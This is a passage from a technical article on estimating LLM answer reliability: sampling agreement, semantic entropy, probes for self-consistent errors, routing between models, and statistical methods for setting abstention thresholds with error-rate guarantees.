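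Measuring agreement among the ten branches also gives the branch that starts with the tenth most probable token as much weight as the branch that starts with the most probable one, so the share of branches that give an answer doesn't estimate the model's probability for that answer. Weighting each branch by its first token's probability would correct this, but it could also give very little weight to a branch with the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the price of 16 glasses, only the tenth branch gave the right answer.

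### Grouping programs by what they do

Comparing the text of sampled programs is a poor way to measure agreement, because programs that look completely different can do the same thing, and changing one character can change what a program does. A system can instead run all the sampled programs on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs. These runs replace the entailment model used for ordinary answers, but programs that differ only on untested inputs still end up in one group.

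Voting over these groups fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a problem on which GPT-4o wrote a correct program 7% of the time, while 23% of its programs shared one error. A vote returns the wrong program, and more samples make this more certain. Requiring at least half of the programs to agree would avoid returning the wrong program here, but the system would then also decline to answer most problems where correct programs are in the minority.

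Some tasks also have several valid outputs, so correct programs can end up in different groups and split the vote. The problem just mentioned, for example, asks the program to replace each question mark in a string with a letter so that the result contains a given target. For the string "??" and the target "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct.

Dai and colleagues check a program against the model's solution to a related problem that probably needs a different algorithm, such as listing all the valid outputs or working backwards from an output to the possible targets. The program is more credible if it is consistent with this independently written solution. For example, its output should appear in the list of valid outputs. The two programs are unlikely to match by accident, because a mistake in one would need a corresponding mistake in the other, which works differently.

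In tests on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where a system could either select a program or decline, the method was 7% more reliable than the strongest alternative. That alternative accepted only programs whose behaviour appeared in at least half of the samples. The method could also select correct behaviour that had a probability as low as 0.07. However, it requires the model to solve additional problems, and some tasks are hard to reverse.

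Branching on the first token can supply varied programs as well. Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, applied a version of it to Llama 3.1 8B and reported more diverse outputs, lower entropy and a 48.8% improvement in the rate at which at least one of two programs passed its tests. This shows that branching finds more working programs, but not that it helps the model tell which ones work. They also measured diversity with an entailment model trained on ordinary sentences, which may not recognise equivalent code.

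### What commercial models allow

Much of this evidence comes from models with downloadable weights, where a developer controls every step, but the usual settings still alter the distribution. *DoubtLess* (2026) reports that the recommended settings for reasoning with Qwen 3 are a temperature of 0.6, sampling limited to the 20 most probable tokens, and a top-p of 0.95. Under these settings, the share of chains that reach a given answer estimates how often the deployed system will give that answer, not the model's unadjusted probability for it.

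Commercial reasoning models offer less control. As the opening section described, Claude Fable 5.1 fixes the sampling settings and OpenAI's reasoning models may withhold token probabilities, but a developer can always send the same request several times. The methods differ in what they need:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Voting, agreement or entropy of the answers | Several replies |
| Vote weighted by a stated percentage | Several replies and a rating of each |
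| Grouping programs by behaviour | Several replies and a safe place to run code |
| Mixing temperatures | Control of the temperature |
| Vote weighted by P(True) | Token probabilities after each chain |
| DeepConf | Probabilities of the top tokens at every step |
| Branching on the first token | Likely first tokens, and a way to continue from each |
| Steadiness of a chain | A way to continue from a partial chain |

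The methods in the first three rows work with any model that returns text, even if the provider hides the reasoning. In Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests, stated percentages reduced the number of chains needed by 30%, compared with 46% for P(True). However, the model could see its full chain when it stated the percentage. If a later request contains only the final answer, the model has less to judge, and the reduction may be smaller.

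## Confident errors and the choice of threshold

Agreement among sampled answers can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. Suppose a model gave "Vitamin C" a probability of 0.99 on the blood-clotting question. Ten random draws would all be "Vitamin C" about 90% of the time. Semantic entropy would then be zero, as it is for a fact the model knows well. The system would return the wrong answer at any threshold that let it answer any questions.

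### How common these errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 random draws at T = 0.5 are all wrong and all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between draws, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of errors in larger models.

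The count depends on the sampling temperature. If a wrong answer has probability 0.9 at T = 1 and the only other answer has probability 0.1, all 15 draws match the wrong answer 21% of the time. At T = 0.5, they all match it 83% of the time.

Some confident errors concern facts that the model can state correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five at T = 0.5. They then asked the same questions with different prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "arctic fox" when instructed to be truthful. The models got 3–14% of the previously correct questions wrong, depending on the model, prompt and question set.

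Between 9% and 43% of these errors were high-certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the certainty score. With semantic entropy from ten draws at T = 1, the share for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B was 22.8% on TriviaQA and 31.2% on Natural Questions. These percentages exclude errors caused by missing knowledge. An error counted as high-certainty if its score passed the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so the draws didn't all have to be identical.

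Simhi and colleagues found even more high-certainty errors at T = 0.5 in the two Mistral models they compared. Lower temperatures also make right answers look more certain, so this doesn't show that certainty is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones at T = 0.5.

Varying the prompt could expose some of these errors, since the model had answered each of these questions correctly under another prompt. It would not help when the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it however the question is worded.

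### Raising the temperature or drawing more answers

A higher temperature makes both confident wrong answers and confident right answers less frequent. Suppose a wrong answer to one question and a right answer to another both have probability 0.99 at T = 1. The wrong answer has a single alternative at 0.01, while the right one has a hundred alternatives at 0.0001 each. At T = 2, the wrong answer falls to 0.91 and the right one to 0.50, so the wrong answer now ranks above the right one.

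Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's probabilities. It can distinguish an answer with probability 0.99 from one with probability 0.90, which ten samples often can't. But if wrong answers have the same probabilities as right ones, even an unlimited number of samples wouldn't separate them.

Tan and colleagues tested other scores on balanced sets in which every wrong answer was self-consistent, and on matching sets in which every wrong answer varied between draws. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets:

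| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Trained probe | 0.909 | 0.807 |
| Trained probe with a second model | 0.937 | 0.864 |

Semantic entropy fails largely because of how the errors were selected. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, no right answer can have lower entropy. The other results are more informative, and token probability helps only a little.

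A probe is a small classifier that predicts correctness from a language model's internal activations. Like ASPIRE, it needs graded answers for training. Its average AUROC on self-consistent errors fell from 0.807 to 0.749 when the training questions came from the other question set.

The last row adds a probe on a second language model, which processes the first model's answer. This can help because different models tend to make different confident errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Part of the gain may come from size, since the second model was larger than the first in every case. In a separate test on Qwen 2.5 7B, second models with 3 billion parameters raised AUROC from 0.825 to at most 0.845, while one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879.

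### Failure at low target error rates

Confident errors matter most when a system must be very reliable, because it then answers only the questions with the best scores. Suppose the model's answers have zero entropy on 300 of 1,000 questions, and 54 of those 300 are wrong. The strictest threshold that still lets the system answer any questions accepts all 300, so declining more questions can't bring its error rate below 18%.

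In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) describe such a floor for Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. Entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system declined to answer almost every question. With Qwen 3 4B on TriviaQA, many right answers and many wrong ones had an entropy of zero.

They remedy this by adding a probe that reads the model's activations just before it starts to answer. The probe estimates the chance that the answer will be right, and a logistic regression combines this estimate with the entropy score. Many answers with zero entropy had different probe scores, so the combined score can rank answers that entropy alone scores the same.

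They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and a set of medical exam questions. Besides AUROC, they measured how far the actual error rate was from the target. For each target between 5% and 30%, they set a threshold on held-out questions and took the absolute difference between the target and the error rate on new questions. The table shows this average miss, in percentage points, and AUROC on TriviaQA:

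| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, both | Average miss, semantic entropy | Average miss, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 21.5 | 5.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Adding the probe greatly reduced the miss for Gemma. For Qwen, it increased the miss even though it improved AUROC, so better separation of right from wrong answers did not guarantee a more reliable threshold.

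Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combined score generally improves on entropy alone. Their detailed results support this much more strongly for scores that take little compute than for semantic entropy. Adding the probe to normalised sequence probability raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Adding it to semantic entropy raised AUROC in only five, and reduced the average miss in only five.

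The miss is also a noisy measure. Each test set had about 150 questions, and if a system answered only 30 of them, one more mistake would raise its error rate by 3.3 points. A system that declined every question had no error rate, so the study used the model's overall error rate instead. This makes a system that refuses everything look as bad as one that answers everything. It probably affected many of the results on the medical exam questions, where the models were right only 17–23% of the time.

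### Token confidence as a second signal

A model might give the same wrong answer in every sample and still assign that answer's tokens fairly low probabilities. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* raises this possibility in a study of when to pass a question from a small model to a larger one. The study used the 1B and 12B Gemma 3 models on 250 GSM8K problems and sampled ten answers per problem from the smaller model at T = 0.7.

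Semantic entropy detected the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871, compared with 0.647 for the average log-probability per token. Combining the two gave 0.852, slightly worse than entropy alone. On 96 synthetic arithmetic problems, token confidence had a below-chance AUROC of about 0.43 in each of two runs. One suggested reason is that harder problems lead to longer written work, and its many predictable connecting words raise the average probability.

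These results don't support the idea that token confidence catches errors that agreement misses, but they don't rule it out. The study doesn't score the problems with zero entropy separately, and it averages token confidence over the whole written solution instead of the final answer. The 0.563 for token probability in Tan and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence, and it suggests that any benefit is small.

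*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* also tests whether a score measures more than how hard a question is. On the synthetic problems, entropy had AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A count based on the digits and operations in each problem, which needs no model, had AUROCs of 0.839 and 0.830. On GSM8K, entropy clearly beat the number of steps in the reference solution, which had an AUROC of 0.649.

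Cost limits this use of agreement. If an answer from the large model costs 12 times as much as one from the small model, drawing ten answers from the small model and sending 56% of the problems to the large one costs 39% more than always using the large model. With five draws, entropy separated errors from correct answers about as well as with ten, and the combined system cost slightly less than the large model alone and was more accurate (52.0% against 48.4%).

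### Setting a threshold on held-out questions

To set a threshold, a developer grades the system's answers to a set of held-out questions and calculates the error rate among answers with confidence above each possible threshold. Phillips and colleagues choose the threshold that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping the observed error rate at or below the target. This gives a reasonable estimate but doesn't guarantee that the system will meet the target on new questions, because the chosen threshold may have met it on the held-out questions by luck.

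Geifman and El-Yaniv replace the observed error rate with an upper bound. If the system accepts m held-out answers and k of them are wrong, the bound b is the solution of

Σ C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m. If the true error rate were b, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be only δ. For one threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is therefore below b with a probability of at least 1 − δ. A developer who compares several thresholds has to divide δ among them.

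Suppose the target is an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence, and the score is the share of ten draws that agree with the returned answer. The developer has 500 held-out questions and three candidate thresholds, so δ is 0.05 / 3 for each:

| Agreement required | Answers accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 300 | 24 | 8.0% | 12.0% |
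| At least 8 of 10 | 400 | 40 | 10.0% | 13.7% |

All three thresholds would be acceptable based on the observed error rates, and the loosest gives 80% coverage. Based on the bound, only unanimous agreement is acceptable, which reduces coverage to 40%. With ten times as many questions and the same proportions, the bound in the middle row would fall to about 9.1%, so the system could answer 60% of questions.

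Guaranteeing a low error rate requires many graded answers. To guarantee with 95% confidence that the error rate at a single threshold is below 10%, a developer needs 29 accepted answers with no errors. To guarantee that it is below 1%, the developer needs 299.

The guarantee assumes that the held-out questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask. The model, the decoding procedure and the score must also stay fixed, and the developer can't have trained or tuned them on those questions. If the grader makes mistakes, the guarantee applies to the error rate as graded, which may differ from the true one. Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee is an average over questions, so the error rate could be 10% overall and much higher on a particular subject.

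Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range of candidates, and divide δ by the number of steps. For the CIFAR-10 network that declined about a fifth of the test images, they obtained a bound just under 1% with about 5,000 held-out images and δ = 0.001. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) that this search may fail to find a threshold that meets the target, because the error rate among accepted answers doesn't always fall as the threshold rises.

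### What conformal abstention guarantees

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues avoid this difficulty by controlling a different quantity, the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. Raising the threshold can only lower this share. If W of n held-out questions receive a wrong answer, the method chooses the lowest threshold for which

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

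The method guarantees that the probability of giving a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over possible sets of held-out questions. An unlucky set can produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds α. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out questions and the new one is equally likely. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give stricter guarantees that hold with high probability for the particular set a developer has.

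A limit on wrong answers as a share of questions asked is weaker than the same limit as a share of answers given. With α = 0.05, the example above would allow a threshold of 9 in 10 agreement, since 25 / 501 is just under 0.05. The system would then answer 300 questions and get 8% of them wrong.

Their scores use sampled answers. Google's Gemini Pro generated a greedy answer and ten random ones at T = 0.9, then judged how many of the ten matched the greedy answer. They tested this score on questions about daily schedules, some with long answers, using 3,200 held-out questions and a limit of 10%. The system declined 11.2% of new questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. With the log-probability of the greedy answer as the score, it declined 21.9% and answered 8.4% wrongly. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well.

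Other methods control the error rate among accepted answers. *COIN* (2025) uses upper confidence bounds, which give a high-probability guarantee like that of Geifman and El-Yaniv. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, use a less cautious rule. Among n held-out questions, let A be the number the system answers and W the number it answers wrongly. A threshold passes if

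(W − α × A) / n + (1 − α) / (n + 1) ≤ 0,

and every stricter candidate threshold must pass too. Raising the threshold can remove right answers as well as wrong ones, so W − α × A can move in either direction. The usual conformal proof doesn't allow this, and Lin and Dong claim control only in the limit of a very large held-out set.

The candidate thresholds also need to be chosen carefully. A threshold that accepts just one right answer fails the test whenever α is below 0.5, so including it would rule out every looser threshold, and the system could not answer anything.

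With a target error rate of 15%, Lin and Dong report average error rates of 14.3% on CoQA and 13.8% on medical multiple-choice questions, though individual runs may have exceeded the target. The system answered 46.2% of the CoQA questions and 58.7% of the medical ones, about six and seven percentage points more than with a method based on confidence bounds.

Applied to the 500 held-out questions with a limit of 10%, the four rules choose different thresholds:

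| Rule | Agreement required | Coverage | What the 10% limit means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed error rate | At least 8 of 10 | 80% | Error rate among these held-out answers, with no guarantee for new ones |
| Conformal abstention | At least 8 of 10 | 80% | Wrong answers among all questions, averaged over held-out sets |
| Lin and Dong | At least 9 of 10 | 60% | Error rate among answers, as the held-out set becomes very large |
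| Upper bound | 10 of 10 | 40% | Error rate among answers, with 95% confidence |

None of these rules can identify which accepted answers are consistent errors. More such errors in the held-out set lead to a stricter threshold, so more questions are declined. If too many unanimous answers are wrong, no threshold on agreement will meet the target.

### After a change in decoding

A threshold is valid only for the procedure that produced the scores. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the expected share of "Vitamin C" in the original example from 0.40 to 0.54. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would then be more likely to return this wrong answer, even though the model had not changed.

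Changing the number of draws has a similar effect. If each draw has a 90% chance of matching the returned answer, all of them match 59% of the time with five draws, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. A rule requiring unanimous agreement therefore becomes much stricter as the number of draws rises. Semantic entropy also tends to increase with more draws.

Switching from random draws to beams can raise or lower an answer's dissimilarity score. In an example from Fadeeva and colleagues, the wrong answer "Tim Allen" scores 0.427 with random draws and 0.313 with beams. A system that accepted answers scoring below 0.35 would therefore withhold it with random draws but return it with beams.

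Changing the number of draws can also change the returned answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* takes the most common answer among the draws, and the small model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 31.2% with three draws to 36.4% with five and 39.2% with ten. This change in answers could have changed the error rate above each threshold even if the scores had stayed the same.

Multiplying the old threshold by a constant doesn't correct for a new sampling temperature or decoder, because the change can also reorder the questions by confidence. If a developer only rescales finished P(True) scores, their order stays the same, and the threshold can be rescaled the same way.

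The guarantees hold despite random variation between draws, as long as the system uses the same sampling procedure for held-out and new questions. They break if the developer uses the held-out questions to choose that procedure without correcting for that choice. A developer who tries five temperatures with three thresholds each has 15 candidates, and must either divide δ among all 15 or choose the temperature on separate questions.

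A developer can sometimes reset the threshold without grading more answers. If only the alternative answers change, the developer can keep the grades of the returned answers and recompute their scores. If the decoder that produces the returned answers changes, any new answers need grades too.
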